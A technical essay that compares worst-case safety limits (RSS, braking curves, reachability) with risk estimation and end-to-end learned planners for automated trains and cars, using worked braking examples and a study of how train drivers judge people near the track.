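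The fail-safe manoeuvre also affects how cautious the car is. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that a comfortable manoeuvre takes longer, so the checker has to look further ahead and avoid more space. Stopping from 50 km/h takes about 4.6 seconds at 3 m/s² and 2 seconds at 7 m/s². Softer braking in the escape plan therefore makes it harder for the car to move freely in traffic.

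### Braking curves on railways

Train protection uses the same kind of worst-case limit. If whatever is ahead cannot move, the last term of the RSS formula disappears, leaving only the train's own response and braking distances. Without the response time, the highest speed from which a train can stop within a distance *d* is √(2*bd*), where *b* is its braking rate. Plotting this speed against the distance to the end of the permitted track gives a *braking curve*. ATP intervenes if the train exceeds the speed the curve gives for its position.

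At the braking rate assumed earlier, the curve allows about 60 km/h at 200 m from the end and 43 km/h at 100 m. The curve does not depend on how likely a collision is, because the train must be able to stop by the end even if the track beyond is empty.

Assuming a fixed stopping point is stricter than the assumption for cars because it ignores the distance that a train ahead would cover while braking. For the two cars at 20 m/s, it would increase the gap from 40 m to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it for cars because traffic could not flow normally, but railways can accept it because signalling already keeps trains far apart.

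Worst-case limits would be much harder to apply to people near the track. Passengers on a platform stand a step or two from the rails, and any of them could fall or jump. If a train had to be able to stop before the nearest person, it could never pass through a station at speed. Railways assume that people on a platform will stay there, as RSS assumes that the pedestrian will wait for the green light.

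### When the assumptions are wrong

The proof behind RSS holds only if the values used in it are right. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found many reasons why they could be wrong, working in a joint project that included Intel, then the owner of Mobileye. The front car may have better tyres or brakes than the model assumes. The rear car may have hot or wet brakes or be on a downhill slope, and in a tight bend it needs some of its tyres' grip for turning.

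Small errors in the assumed values can cause a collision. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 m shorter. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at about 23 km/h, despite having kept the required gap and responded correctly.

A car designed to assume the worst about everything might be too cautious to use. With the other values unchanged, the safe gap is about 13 m if the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and 96 m if it can brake at only 2 m/s² on a slippery road. If a car always kept a 96 m gap, other drivers would constantly pull into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. Reachability analysis has a similar problem in dense traffic, because other drivers could legally reach most of the space ahead.

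Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares where they stop. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car closes in by 0.75 m during its response time and by another 1.1 m before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of almost 1.9 m. The original proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes. Koopman and colleagues propose an extra term to correct the formula.

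Supporters of worst-case limits reply that the assumptions are at least public. Anyone can see that the model allows for braking at 8 m/s² and argue for 10. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. One participant in the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests the more modest name "provable safety modulo assumptions". *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar distance with what it calls regulatory parameters, in connection with UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. For two cars at 20 m/s, its danger rating starts to rise when the gap falls below about 40 m. The rating increases gradually from 0 to 1, which makes the limit a kind of risk score.

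Excessive caution can also be partly remedied by adapting the limits to current conditions. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), a model estimates the road surface and visibility from camera images. The assumed braking rate depends on the surface, and poor visibility increases the following distance. As with measured rail grip, the limits are then only as reliable as the measurements.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own strict bounds and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car is in the set it has selected. They criticize "worst" cases that are only very likely to hold, because choosing such a value "simply buries the problem". I think this is the most serious objection to the claim that worst-case designs avoid estimating risk. Someone who assumes a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s² has judged that harder braking is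 rare enough to ignore, which is a risk estimate made at design time.

Pek and Althoff make the related criticism that other drivers may not follow the common-sense rules of RSS. Their own method also starts by assuming that others obey traffic rules, but it adjusts its prediction for any road user who breaks them. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting property *legal safety*. The car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules, but a driver who runs a red light without warning can still hit it.

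### One model from sensors to trajectory

In a conventional driving system, engineers train the detector separately from the planner. The detector's training therefore penalises a one-metre error in the position of a car parked in a side street as much as the same error for a pedestrian directly ahead, even though the second error matters more for safety.

An *end-to-end* model learns the whole route from sensor data to trajectory together. During training, the computer measures the error in the final trajectory and works backwards to find how much each part of the model contributed. By the chain rule, the correction to a perception setting *θ* is proportional to

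(effect of the trajectory on the error) × (effect of perception on the trajectory) × (effect of *θ* on perception)

The middle factor is large for the pedestrian but close to zero for the parked car, because moving the car by a metre would hardly change the plan. Training therefore makes perception more accurate where accuracy affects driving, without anyone specifying a risk for each object.

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, an influential early example. UniAD has separate components for tracking road users, mapping the road, forecasting movements, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. The components pass on lists of learned numbers instead of objects described only by a class and a box, so later components can use details that a box would leave out. Hu, Yang and colleagues first trained the perception components alone,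 because that made training more stable, and then trained everything together.

They also tested versions with some of the components missing:

| Version | Average distance from the recorded human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared image processing, separate output for each task | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Planning with tracking, mapping and movement forecasts | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
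| Full design, including occupied space | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The full UniAD design has less than half the collision rate of the version with separate outputs. Most of the improvement over the planning-only version came with the prediction of occupied space. This prediction also allows a final correction that moves the planned path away from cells likely to be occupied. In another test, the correction reduced the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% but moved the path slightly further from the human one. Because the correction works much like a risk field, UniAD is not a pure example of a design without risk estimates.

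These collision rates come from recorded drives. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD's evaluation was *open-loop*, meaning the model planned a path for each recorded moment but did not drive the car. Other road users could not react to it, and a small steering error could not grow over the next few seconds. The results show that joint training produces better plans for recorded scenes, but they are much weaker evidence that it improves driving.

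More recent results also support joint training. In *UniTeD* (2026), combining perception and planning in one model raised PDMS, a composite driving score, by 2.8 points compared with separate modules. Changing how the model generates its perception results added only 0.7 points.

Waymo, which has driverless cars on the road, trains its model end to end but does not rely on it alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned numerical representations, with errors propagated back through all of them during training. The model also produces a conventional list of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which a separate onboard layer can use to validate the model's trajectories.

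According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo has more experience than most of its rivals, but it benefits if regulators accept this argument, and it did not publish figures from those trials with the claim. Axios considers the debate unsettled.

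### Looking inside a learned planner

Suppose a car controlled by an end-to-end network that outputs only steering and braking brakes too late for a cyclist. With an explicit risk estimate, an investigator could check whether the system missed the cyclist, predicted the wrong path or gave the collision too little weight. The network's outputs don't show which of these happened. Engineers also have no risk threshold to lower, so they have to retrain the network and then test whether it has become worse at something else.

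Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes this objection to pure end-to-end systems, and Hu and colleagues consider networks without intermediate tasks inadequate for both safety and interpretability. Their own design can show its detections and forecasts, but these do not always explain the plan. In one case, the planned path stayed reasonable although the tracker had missed an object. The planner evidently had other evidence of the object, but an investigator who relied on the tracker's output would find no reason for the manoeuvre.

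Training also involves judgements about risk. UniAD is trained with a penalty for collisions, and the size of that penalty helps determine how the model balances avoiding a collision against following the path a human driver took. A danger that never appears in the training data has no influence. Hu and colleagues found that most of UniAD's failures occurred in unusual situations, such as scenes with large lorries and trailers.

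*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the public evidence for end-to-end driving models consists mainly of benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need a mechanism that monitors or restricts the learned planner while the car is driving.

### Checking each trajectory

A separate checker only has to determine whether a trajectory is safe, which is easier than explaining how a network produced it. For example, an engineer can verify that a path stays 2 m from a pedestrian without knowing anything about the network's millions of parameters.

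Waymo's validation layer, which the company calls non-negotiable, checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based, so its reliability depends partly on learned components.

Other checkers are entirely learned. *DriveVer* (2026) presents a small network that receives camera images, the car's motion and a proposed trajectory, and returns a safety score and a corrected path. The network takes 80 ms, so running it after the planner would use most of the 100 ms that planners commonly have. Its score is also a risk estimate, though for a whole trajectory rather than an obstacle, so the checker supplies the estimate that the end-to-end planner omits.

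*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes several other kinds of checks. Some apply RSS distances, and others compare the planned path with the predicted movements of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback controller if there is a hazard. Some detect when the sensor data are unlike anything in the training data. The paper's own monitor is for models that write out their reasoning before they drive, and it checks whether the trajectory matches the stated manoeuvre. It could detect a car that accelerates after the model has stated that it will yield. It would not detect the error if the model missed a pedestrian and both its reasoning and its trajectory continued straight ahead, because the two would match.

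A checker adds little safety if it fails at the same moments as the planner. Suppose, with invented figures, that one plan in 10,000 is unsafe and the checker misses one unsafe plan in 100. If the failures are independent, one plan in a million is unsafe and gets past the checker. But if half of the unsafe plans occur because low sun has blinded a camera that the checker also uses, and the checker misses all of those, the rate rises about fiftyfold, to roughly one plan in 20,000.

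The checker therefore needs good information of its own. *AutoAgent0* (2026) builds a more accurate description of the scene for the checker, because an end-to-end planner's internal picture may lack an important road user. Another approach is to bound the perception errors. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes "perception contracts", which researchers use to prove that the uncertainty in a neural network's output stays within certain limits. The guarantee is statistical, but a worst-case checker can use those limits to add a margin to each distance.

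Some dangers are also hard to express as limits. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A distance check would allow the car to drive past, while a model with a broader understanding of the scene could suggest another route.

### Worst-case checks around other planners

Worst-case limits work well for excluding trajectories but poorly for choosing among those that remain, so many designs combine them with a planner that estimates risk or is trained to drive. The planner proposes or ranks trajectories, and the car may follow only those that satisfy the limits.

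*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a large language model to propose driving actions and reachability analysis to check them. The software describes the traffic scene in words, including the speed of each nearby vehicle and optionally the time to a collision, and prompts the model to rank combinations of actions, such as braking while staying in lane. It translates each combination into a logical formula and adds the traffic rules. Reachability analysis then computes which positions and speeds the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding other road users. If the car has no reachable state at some time step, the software rejects the combination and tries the next. If no combination passes, or the model's response arrives too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

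The language model can therefore invent a vehicle or misjudge a distance without directly causing a collision. Computing the exact set of safe states is generally infeasible, so the software uses a slightly larger one. If this larger set is empty, no safe trajectory exists and the rejection is correct. But there may be no trajectory the car can drive even when the set isn't empty, which is one reason the design needs the fail-safe plan. The guarantee also depends on the forecasts of other vehicles' movements. Lin and colleagues tested their design both with all the movements those vehicles might make and with only the most likely ones. Forecasts limited to likely movements give no protection from a driver who does something unlikely.

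In *AutoAgent0*, a recovery planner takes over when the checker rejects all of the learned planner's proposed trajectories, because a car that only rejected plans could remain stuck behind an obstacle. If the checker often rejects every proposal, the recovery planner does much of the driving, and the car behaves as cautiously as if it had no learned planner. It is therefore as important to measure how often the checker intervenes in ordinary traffic as how many collisions it prevents.

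A worst-case check could also correct errors in a risk score. In the 2025 train model, a person at the closest distance scored 15, one point too low for emergency braking. An added rule could require the emergency brake whenever someone is on the track and the service brake cannot stop the train in time. The score would still control the train's response at longer distances, where there is time to find out whether the shape on the track is a person. The rule would need a detection threshold, with the same trade-off between braking for shadows and braking too late.

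## Whether risk can be estimated before an action is chosen

Diagrams of automated trains usually show one module estimating how dangerous an obstacle is, then another using that estimate to choose a response. This order suits estimates such as a person's present position and speed, which are the same whether or not the train is about to brake. Collision probability and severity are harder to estimate before a response is chosen, because both depend on what the train does next.

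### A person 400 m ahead

Suppose a train is travelling at 80 km/h and a person beside the track 400 m ahead may step onto it. The service brake slows the train at 0.7 m/s² and the emergency brake at 1.2 m/s², and both respond instantly. If the train holds its speed, it reaches the person in 18 seconds.

From 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the train needs about 353 m to stop with the service brake and 206 m with the emergency brake. That leaves 47 m and 194 m to spare, so service braking must start within 2.1 seconds and emergency braking within 8.7 seconds. The table gives the result at the point where the person would be.

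| Braking starts after | Service brake | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 47 m short | Stops 194 m short |
| 2 s | Stops 3 m short | Stops 150 m short |
| 3 s | Arrives at 19 km/h | Stops 128 m short |
| 5 s | Arrives at 34 km/h | Stops 83 m short |
| 8 s | Arrives at 49 km/h | Stops 16 m short |
| 10 s | Arrives at 56 km/h | Arrives at 30 km/h |

The risk to this person depends on which brake the train will use. After three seconds, it is zero with the emergency brake and well above zero with only the service brake. Real brakes also take time to build up force, and a two-second delay would use up almost the whole margin for a gentle stop.

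The assessing module could always report the risk of doing nothing before an action is chosen. That figure can rank several obstacles by urgency, but it doesn't determine the response. If the chance that the person will be on the track is 5% whether the train is 400 m, 300 m or 150 m away, the risk of doing nothing is the same at each distance, a 5% chance of a collision at 80 km/h. But the service brake is enough at 400 m, only the emergency brake is enough at 300 m, and at 150 m even the emergency brake leaves an impact at about 42 km/h. The decision layer therefore also needs the time left before each brake can no longer prevent a collision.

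The action changes both the probability and the severity of a collision. A train that starts service braking after three seconds reaches the person after about 27 seconds instead of 18. If there is a 1% chance each second that the person steps onto the track and stays there, the collision probability rises from about 17% to 24%, while the impact speed falls from 80 to 19 km/h. If the person is merely crossing, the extra nine seconds may let them get clear. The assessing module can't determine which effect is larger without the train's arrival time.

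Cars have the same problem with more possible actions, which is why many of their planners calculate risk for each trajectory. Chia (2025), in *Real-time Recursive Risk Assessment For Autonomous Vehicles*, criticizes design-time assessment for concentrating on malfunctions and not measuring the risks of the car's own evasive actions. Chia's method combines a risk figure for the scene, taken from camera images, with one for the car's control settings. A companion method for roadside cameras gives the scene figure, warnings and a time to collision, but no figure for control settings. A roadside unit can warn of a pedestrian at a junction before a car arrives, but the danger still depends on how the car then drives.

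### What another look is worth

Waiting before braking gives the train's cameras more time to record what a person ahead is doing. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on which brakes could still stop the train in time.

Suppose a service stop carries a loss of 1, an emergency stop 10 and a collision at full speed 10,000. There is a 2% chance that the person will step out, and one more look, at three seconds, would show whether they will. Braking gently now carries a loss of 1. Waiting for the look carries no loss if the person stays put and a loss of 10 if they step out, an average of 0.2, so the look reduces the expected loss by 0.8.

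If the rails are damp and allow a deceleration of no more than 0.7 m/s², the emergency brake is no stronger than the service brake, and a train that waits three seconds can no longer stop in time. If a collision at 19 km/h counts as a loss of 2,000, the expected loss is 40 for waiting and still 1 for braking now. The person, the camera and the uncertainty are unchanged, but waiting is now better only if the chance of the person stepping out is below 0.05%, compared with 10% on dry rails.

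The look also has to be very reliable. If it misses one in a hundred of the people who will step out, and the train then carries on at full speed, waiting on dry rails has an expected loss of about 2.2, which is worse than braking at once. The break-even point is roughly one miss in 250. There would be time for more looks before the emergency brake's deadline at 8.7 seconds, but a camera's errors tend to repeat from frame to frame, as the signal post mistaken for a person showed.

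The train can also start braking while it continues to observe the person. After three seconds of service braking, it is travelling at 72 km/h and still has 47 m to spare. If the person has moved away, the train can release the brake and accelerate back to its original speed at 0.5 m/s², losing about a third of a second in total. This is usually better than waiting at full speed, because it keeps a gentle stop possible with almost no delay. However, passengers feel every application of the brake, and a train that did this for a hundred people along its route would lose about half a minute.

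A module that only outputs a single risk figure can't represent the choice to brake for three seconds, because the value of braking comes partly from what the system will learn in that time. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent it, at least in principle, because it models actions and later observations together.

Perception also helps determine how much time is left. In one Europe's Rail use case, the perception system estimates the grip between wheel and rail from signs such as wet rails, rain and snow. It passes the estimate to the braking control systems, which can then adjust the train's braking curve. If the perception system can't make the estimate, it must report that so the train can fall back on another assumption.

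### Speed and the distance a train can see

The 400 m example assumes sensors that can recognise a person at that distance, but the Dutch system did so only at 50–70 m. At 80 km/h, a train that first detects someone 70 m ahead will still be travelling at about 65 km/h when it reaches them, even with immediate emergency braking. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the train's speed, which is chosen before there is an obstacle to assess.

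Europe's Rail includes this dependence in a use case for *on-sight* driving, in which a train must be able to stop within the distance it can see. It works as a loop:

1. Measure how far the sensors can see.
2. Calculate the distance they need to see, from the train's speed and braking ability.
3. If the view is long enough, remove any speed restriction that was due to poor visibility.
4. If it is too short, set a restriction or a stopping point at the limit of the view.
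5. Measure again as the train moves.

The loop protects against an obstacle that appears at the edge of the fog. If visibility falls to zero, the train stops and reports this, and staff check whether the sensors are wrong.

Following these steps literally could make the train speed up and slow down repeatedly. Suppose the on-sight limit is 40 km/h and the sensors can see 60 m ahead. At 40 km/h, the train needs 88 m to stop with its service brake, so the system restricts it to about 33 km/h. Once it has slowed to 30 km/h, it needs only 50 m. If step 2 uses the train's current speed, 60 m is now enough, so the system removes the restriction and the train accelerates until it needs the restriction again. Step 2 should instead use the speed the train would reach without the restriction.

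The same dependence applies to identifying the ego track. In the use case, if the system can follow the train's track only a short way ahead, the train slows to a speed at which that distance is enough. If the system can't identify the track at all, the train stops. The working group left the distance required at each speed for others to define.

A separate use case on reduced visibility lists causes less obvious than fog: dirt on a sensor, a failed component, a curve, a tunnel wall and a train on the next track. The system has to work out its remaining view from sensor data, and for curves and walls from its knowledge of the route. How far it can see also depends on the object. The Dutch system recognised trains from further away than people, so a speed that is safe for stopping behind another train may be too high for stopping before a person.

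These cases reverse the usual order of assessment and decision, because the chosen speed determines how much warning the assessment can give. Which speeds are acceptable depends in turn on the assessment of visibility.

### The horn

A train sounds its horn to change what a person or animal does, so a forecast made beforehand is soon out of date. In a use case from Europe's Rail, the train sounds its horn for people on or near the track, people too close to the edge of a platform, and wandering livestock. The train continues without braking if they move away, and slows down or stops if the danger remains.

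The use case doesn't specify how long to wait for a reaction. In the 400 m example, waiting three seconds would rule out a gentle stop. The general obstacle use case avoids this problem for people on the track, because the train sets a stopping point without first waiting for a reaction to the horn.

Sounding the horn can also provide information that watching alone can't. Suppose one person in five beside the track hasn't noticed the train. Of those who have noticed it, 80% step back within two seconds of hearing the horn, and none of those who haven't do. If a person doesn't step back in that time, the probability that they are unaware of the train rises from 20% to about 56%. A system can use this evidence only if the component that interprets the person's behaviour receives the time at which the horn sounded.

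The train must also detect whether its horn worked. Foreste and colleagues consider doing this with a microphone in the perception system, which normally supplies information for decisions. They suggest that the train's own report of the horn's status might then need a less strict reliability target.

### Safety margins and thresholds

Problems can also arise when the assessment and decision layers each allow for uncertainty without accounting for the other's allowance. Suppose the perception module measures the distance to a person as 400 m but reports 360 m, to allow for a 10% error. The service brake can still stop the train gently, with 7 m to spare. If the decision layer treats 360 m as the raw measurement and subtracts another 10%, it plans for 324 m. That distance is too short for the service brake, so the train makes an unnecessary emergency stop.

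The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Each team may assume that the other has added the margin, so the train has none. Testing the modules separately may not reveal either mistake, because each module meets its own specification. A simple remedy is for the perception module to report its best estimate with the likely error, and for the decision layer to add the margin once.

A risk threshold can make a vehicle's commands switch back and forth even when the estimates are good. Suppose a train brakes whenever the estimated collision probability exceeds 3%. The true value is exactly 3%, and random errors in the estimate have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With ten independent readings a second, the command would change about five times a second.

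Using two thresholds prevents most of this. If the train starts braking above 4.5% and releases the brake only below 1.5%, the same errors would change the command about once every 75 seconds, but the train would react later when the risk really is rising. The decision layer can apply both thresholds without a joint design if it stores whether the brake is on. The same risk score can then rightly lead to different commands.

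### One safety function, two analyses

Foreste and colleagues on the R2DATO safety team found it hard to separate detection from reaction, but their analysis covered only reaction. A different team was responsible for perception.

The 400 m example suggests why the split is difficult. If detection is three seconds late, the train can no longer stop gently but still has time for an emergency stop, whereas a nine-second delay makes a collision unavoidable if the person is on the track. An analyst who studies only perception can't tell how serious a delay is, because that depends on the brakes and on how the processing module uses them.

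The teams responsible for perception and reaction also have to divide the permitted failure rate between them. If stopping for a person may fail once in ten million hours, and each team allows its own part to fail that often, the complete function could fail twice as often as permitted.

Foreste and colleagues call for a comparison of the separate analyses and a combined hazard log, also covering remote driving and the operational functions. They didn't know whether anyone had planned this work, and their December 2025 revision lists it as an action for later phases. R2DATO's end date was 31 May 2026, according to Europe's Rail's *TE06 Enabler 6*. The analysis also identifies a need for clearer operational descriptions of the processing module's specific reactions to dangerous situations.

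This is good evidence that engineers have to analyse the safety of detection and reaction together, but weaker evidence against putting them in separate software modules. The team reported the finding as a limit of their analysis and didn't compare a separated design with a combined one. The specification they worked from is meant to let operators interchange the modules.

### Asking for help only when it could change the plan

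Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, estimate the value of further information for cars. Their car has a fast onboard detector and planner, and can query a more capable vision-language model on a remote computer. The remote model may recognise an object that the car can't, but its answer takes longer. Many systems send such queries at fixed intervals or whenever a detection is uncertain, but this car sends one only if the answer could improve its plan.

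The method, called SIGMA, works roughly as follows:

1. The detector marks an object as possibly unknown if its confidence is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.8.
2. The system generates several plausible versions of the scene, with the obstacles in slightly different places.
3. It runs the planner on each version and compares the cost of the resulting plan with that of a cautious plan based on what the car knows now.
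4. It averages the savings and subtracts penalties for the query and the delay.
5. It sends the query only if the result is high enough and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

The average saving in step 4 is the *expected planning gain*:

gain = average of (cost of cautious plan − cost of plan with uncertainty resolved) / cost of cautious plan

If the cautious plan scores 100, where lower is better, and the plans for three equally likely resolved scenes score 100, 100 and 70, the average is 90 and the gain is 10%. The gain is about zero for an unfamiliar object far from the car's path, however uncertain the detection is. If an answer arrives late or gives a path the car can't follow, the car stays on the onboard planner's path.

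Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in the CARLA driving simulator, on a 110 m route with seven vehicles and four unfamiliar objects. SIGMA sent two queries, while a system that queried every five seconds sent four. The car finished in 22.35 seconds on average with SIGMA, 24.09 with the five-second interval and 25.94 with no remote help. Lengthening the interval to 5.5 seconds cut the time to 23.53, about a third of the way to SIGMA's result, so part of SIGMA's advantage came from the unlucky timing of the five-second queries.

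A further test varied the number of unfamiliar objects, with 30 runs for each setting.

| Unfamiliar objects | No remote help | Fixed interval | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.47 s | 42.31 s | 43.00 s |
| 1 | 48.05 s | 44.02 s | 44.86 s |
| 2 | 55.36 s | 47.60 s | 45.44 s |

SIGMA was slightly slower than the fixed interval when there were no unfamiliar objects or only one, but faster when there were two. Its success rate stayed close to 100%, more than 6% higher than the next-best system's.

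The largest difference was at a crossroads with an unfamiliar static object and an unfamiliar vehicle moving at 4 m/s. Without remote help, the car always failed because it treated both objects so cautiously that its planner couldn't find a way through. With fixed queries, it followed the slow vehicle and finished in 23.40 seconds. With SIGMA, it sent a query while following the vehicle. The reply showed that it could overtake, and it finished in 17.28 seconds.

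These results support the claim that the importance of an uncertainty depends on the available plans, because SIGMA must run the planner to find which uncertainties matter. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the planner's cost function measures deviation from the intended path, control effort and smoothness, and collision avoidance is a separate constraint. The gain is positive when more information would lower the plan's cost below that of the cautious plan. Information that revealed an extra danger would raise the plan's cost, which counts against sending the query.

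This matters less while the car treats everything unfamiliar as an obstacle, but it can only do that if its detector picks out the object first. On test images, the detector identified only 61% of unfamiliar objects as unknown. For a train, the measure would need to include the harm that an answer could prevent, and the deadline would have to be based on how quickly the train can brake. In the 400 m example, an answer that takes two seconds would arrive just in time for a gentle stop, while one that takes four would leave only the emergency brake.

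### Why engineers still separate the modules

The strongest practical reason for separating detection from reaction is that engineers can test each on its own. They can run a detector on thousands of labelled images without a train and count how often it misses a person. They can test the reactions with invented obstacles, including some too dangerous to stage. With five detectors and four types of train, separate testing requires nine sets of tests plus checks of the connections, while a fully combined design could need twenty.

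Separation also makes replacement easier. Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways* describes a commercial architecture that can accept new generations of sensors without structural changes. This is the vendor's own claim, but the aim is sensible because trains usually stay in service much longer than cameras or computers. The onboard product also classifies objects to determine whether a situation needs attention, so even a separate perception system may do some of the risk assessment.

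A record of the data passed between the modules also helps assign responsibility after an accident, which matters to railways that buy the two modules from different companies.

Machine learning is another reason to keep perception separate from the rest of the system. In slides from 2025, the German research project safe.trAIn shows perception and incident prevention as separate additions to a GoA2 train. The project assumes that obstacle detection currently requires machine learning, and notes that rail has no safety standard for AI-based perception. Keeping the learned part separate lets engineers use established methods for the rest. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) also treats the safety case for learned perception as a separate subject.

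Much of this is compatible with the argument for interdependence, because two calculations can depend on each other and still run in different modules. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, makes a similar distinction for software that changes its own configuration while running. Such software usually follows a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, with shared knowledge, but engineers may put analysis and planning in one component or two. Mahdavi Hezavehi also argues that the software should estimate each option's risk at runtime, along with its benefit and cost, and finds that designers have largely ignored this.

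### Passing on more than one number

A workable compromise is to keep the modules separate but replace the single risk score with a risk for each possible action, its uncertainty and a deadline. A train has so few actions that the list is short. For the person 400 m ahead, with a possible distance error of 10%, it might contain the following:

| Action | Result if the person is on the track | Latest start at 400 m | Latest start if the true distance is 360 m |
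|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Collision at 80 km/h | – | – |
| Service braking | Stops in time | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Emergency braking | Stops in time | 8.7 s | 6.9 s |

The message would also need the probability that the person will be on the track at each moment, with and without the horn being sounded. The decision layer could then use the probability for the time when the train would arrive. For a car, the list would contain candidate trajectories, and the planner would have to send them to the assessing module first.

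Perception supplies the distance and the forecast for the table, but the deadlines also depend on the train's speed, the rail grip and the state of the brakes. Engineers could calculate the deadlines in the decision layer, so that perception doesn't depend on a particular train's brakes. The interface would then carry the forecast and its errors, and a small, testable calculation would turn them into a risk for each action.

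This requires a forecast, which perception doesn't pass on in the X2Rail-4 design. Adding one means more data to check and more ways for the modules' outputs to conflict. A forecast also doesn't fully capture the value of waiting for another image, because a deadline gives the time available but not how much the next image is likely to reveal. The decision layer would also need an estimate of that, or a simple rule such as braking gently while it waits.

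The system also needs a default action for when the service brake's deadline arrives and it still can't predict whether the person will step out. The train could start service braking automatically and release the brake if the person moves away. Without a default, the decision layer might wait for a clearer estimate until only the emergency brake could stop the train. With a distance error of 10%, the default would have to take effect after 0.3 seconds, so the train would begin to brake almost at once.

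## Whether estimates about people, animals and other trains can be relied on

Deciding when to brake for a person beside the track requires predicting whether they will step onto it. Train drivers make such predictions every day, so their reasoning suggests what information a machine might need.

### How train drivers judge people

In interviews, Müller and Schmidt showed 15 still images taken from a train's point of view to 33 German train drivers, who had about 20 years' experience on average. The drivers rated the danger in each image from 1 to 10, explained their rating, and described what would make the situation more or less dangerous. The researchers then sorted 11,741 of the drivers' statements by topic. The table shows the average ratings for seven of the images.

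| Image | Danger rating |
|---|---|
| Several people on a platform, all behind the safety line | 1.9 |
| One person in a hood at the end of a platform, staring towards the tracks | 2.2 |
| Track worker walking between two tracks | 4.4 |
| Five sheep next to the track | 6.7 |
| Person walking between the rails towards the train | 7.9 |
| Pram on the track, with nobody in sight | 8.0 |
| Fallen birch on the track | 8.1 |

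The image with the most people got the lowest danger rating because they were on a platform, where people belong. The image of the empty pram got one of the highest, and several drivers expected a distraught parent to run onto the track to save it. A system that rated danger by counting people near the rails would rate the platform too high and the pram too low.

About 40% of the statements were about people. Nearly a third of those were about what a person's actions meant or the person's state of mind, such as whether they had noticed the train. For objects and animals, the drivers mostly discussed what the thing was. The drivers also rarely mentioned the consequences of hitting a person, perhaps because such a collision almost always kills the person and almost never harms the train. If so, the severity of hitting a person is easy to estimate, and nearly all the difficulty is in estimating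 the probability.

The drivers inferred people's states of mind from visible cues. They thought that people who had turned their backs or were talking to each other were less likely to notice the train, and that a track worker who raised a hand would stay clear. The meaning of some cues depended on the circumstances. A hood could mean that the person couldn't see the train, but in bright sunshine it made some drivers suspect suicidal intentions. The drivers sometimes disagreed about what a cue meant. Müller and Schmidt conclude that "all simple rules fail" and doubt that adding more rules would help.

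One driver's account shows why people's intentions matter so much for trains. Rosić's (2024) Serbian doctoral thesis, *Development of a Methodology for Defining an Acceptable Level of Risk*, quotes a driver who was travelling at 80 km/h and saw a woman standing right beside a railway bridge. Sensing that something was wrong, the driver sounded the horn and braked at once. About 300 m before an unofficial crossing, the driver was certain that she would step onto the track. As in the 400 m example, waiting for her to move would have ruled out a gentle stop.

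A story like this can't show how often drivers have the same feeling about someone who then stays put. Müller and Schmidt's study has a similar limit, because it recorded which cues drivers mention but not whether those cues predict anything. The ratings are also a poor source of weights for a risk score, because the images didn't show the train's speed, so each driver had to assume one, and the researchers used the ratings only to compare the images approximately.

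Even a valid cue may be of little use in predicting what one person will do. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people beside the track steps onto it, and that hoods are twice as common among those who do as among those who don't. Seeing a hood then raises the probability only to about 1 in 5,000. A useful forecast would need several strong cues that each add information the others don't.

### What drivers know in advance

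Drivers also rely on knowledge that no camera on the train could supply. In Müller and Schmidt's interviews, some drivers said they wouldn't worry about a leaning tree if it had been leaning for months. One driver said he or she would find a person in the woods alarming unless a hiking trail ran beside the line. A person alone on a platform is normal if a passenger train is due, but more suspicious otherwise.

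Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight current and former British railway workers, most of whom had driven trains. Two of them stressed that a driver must know the positions of signals and level crossings kilometres before reaching them. Learning a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months. Drivers also depend on signallers for information about hazards they can't see yet. These accounts support the view that a driver starts estimating well before an obstacle comes into sight. However, the interviews were about safety and automation in general, so they don't show how well anyone judges a particular obstacle.

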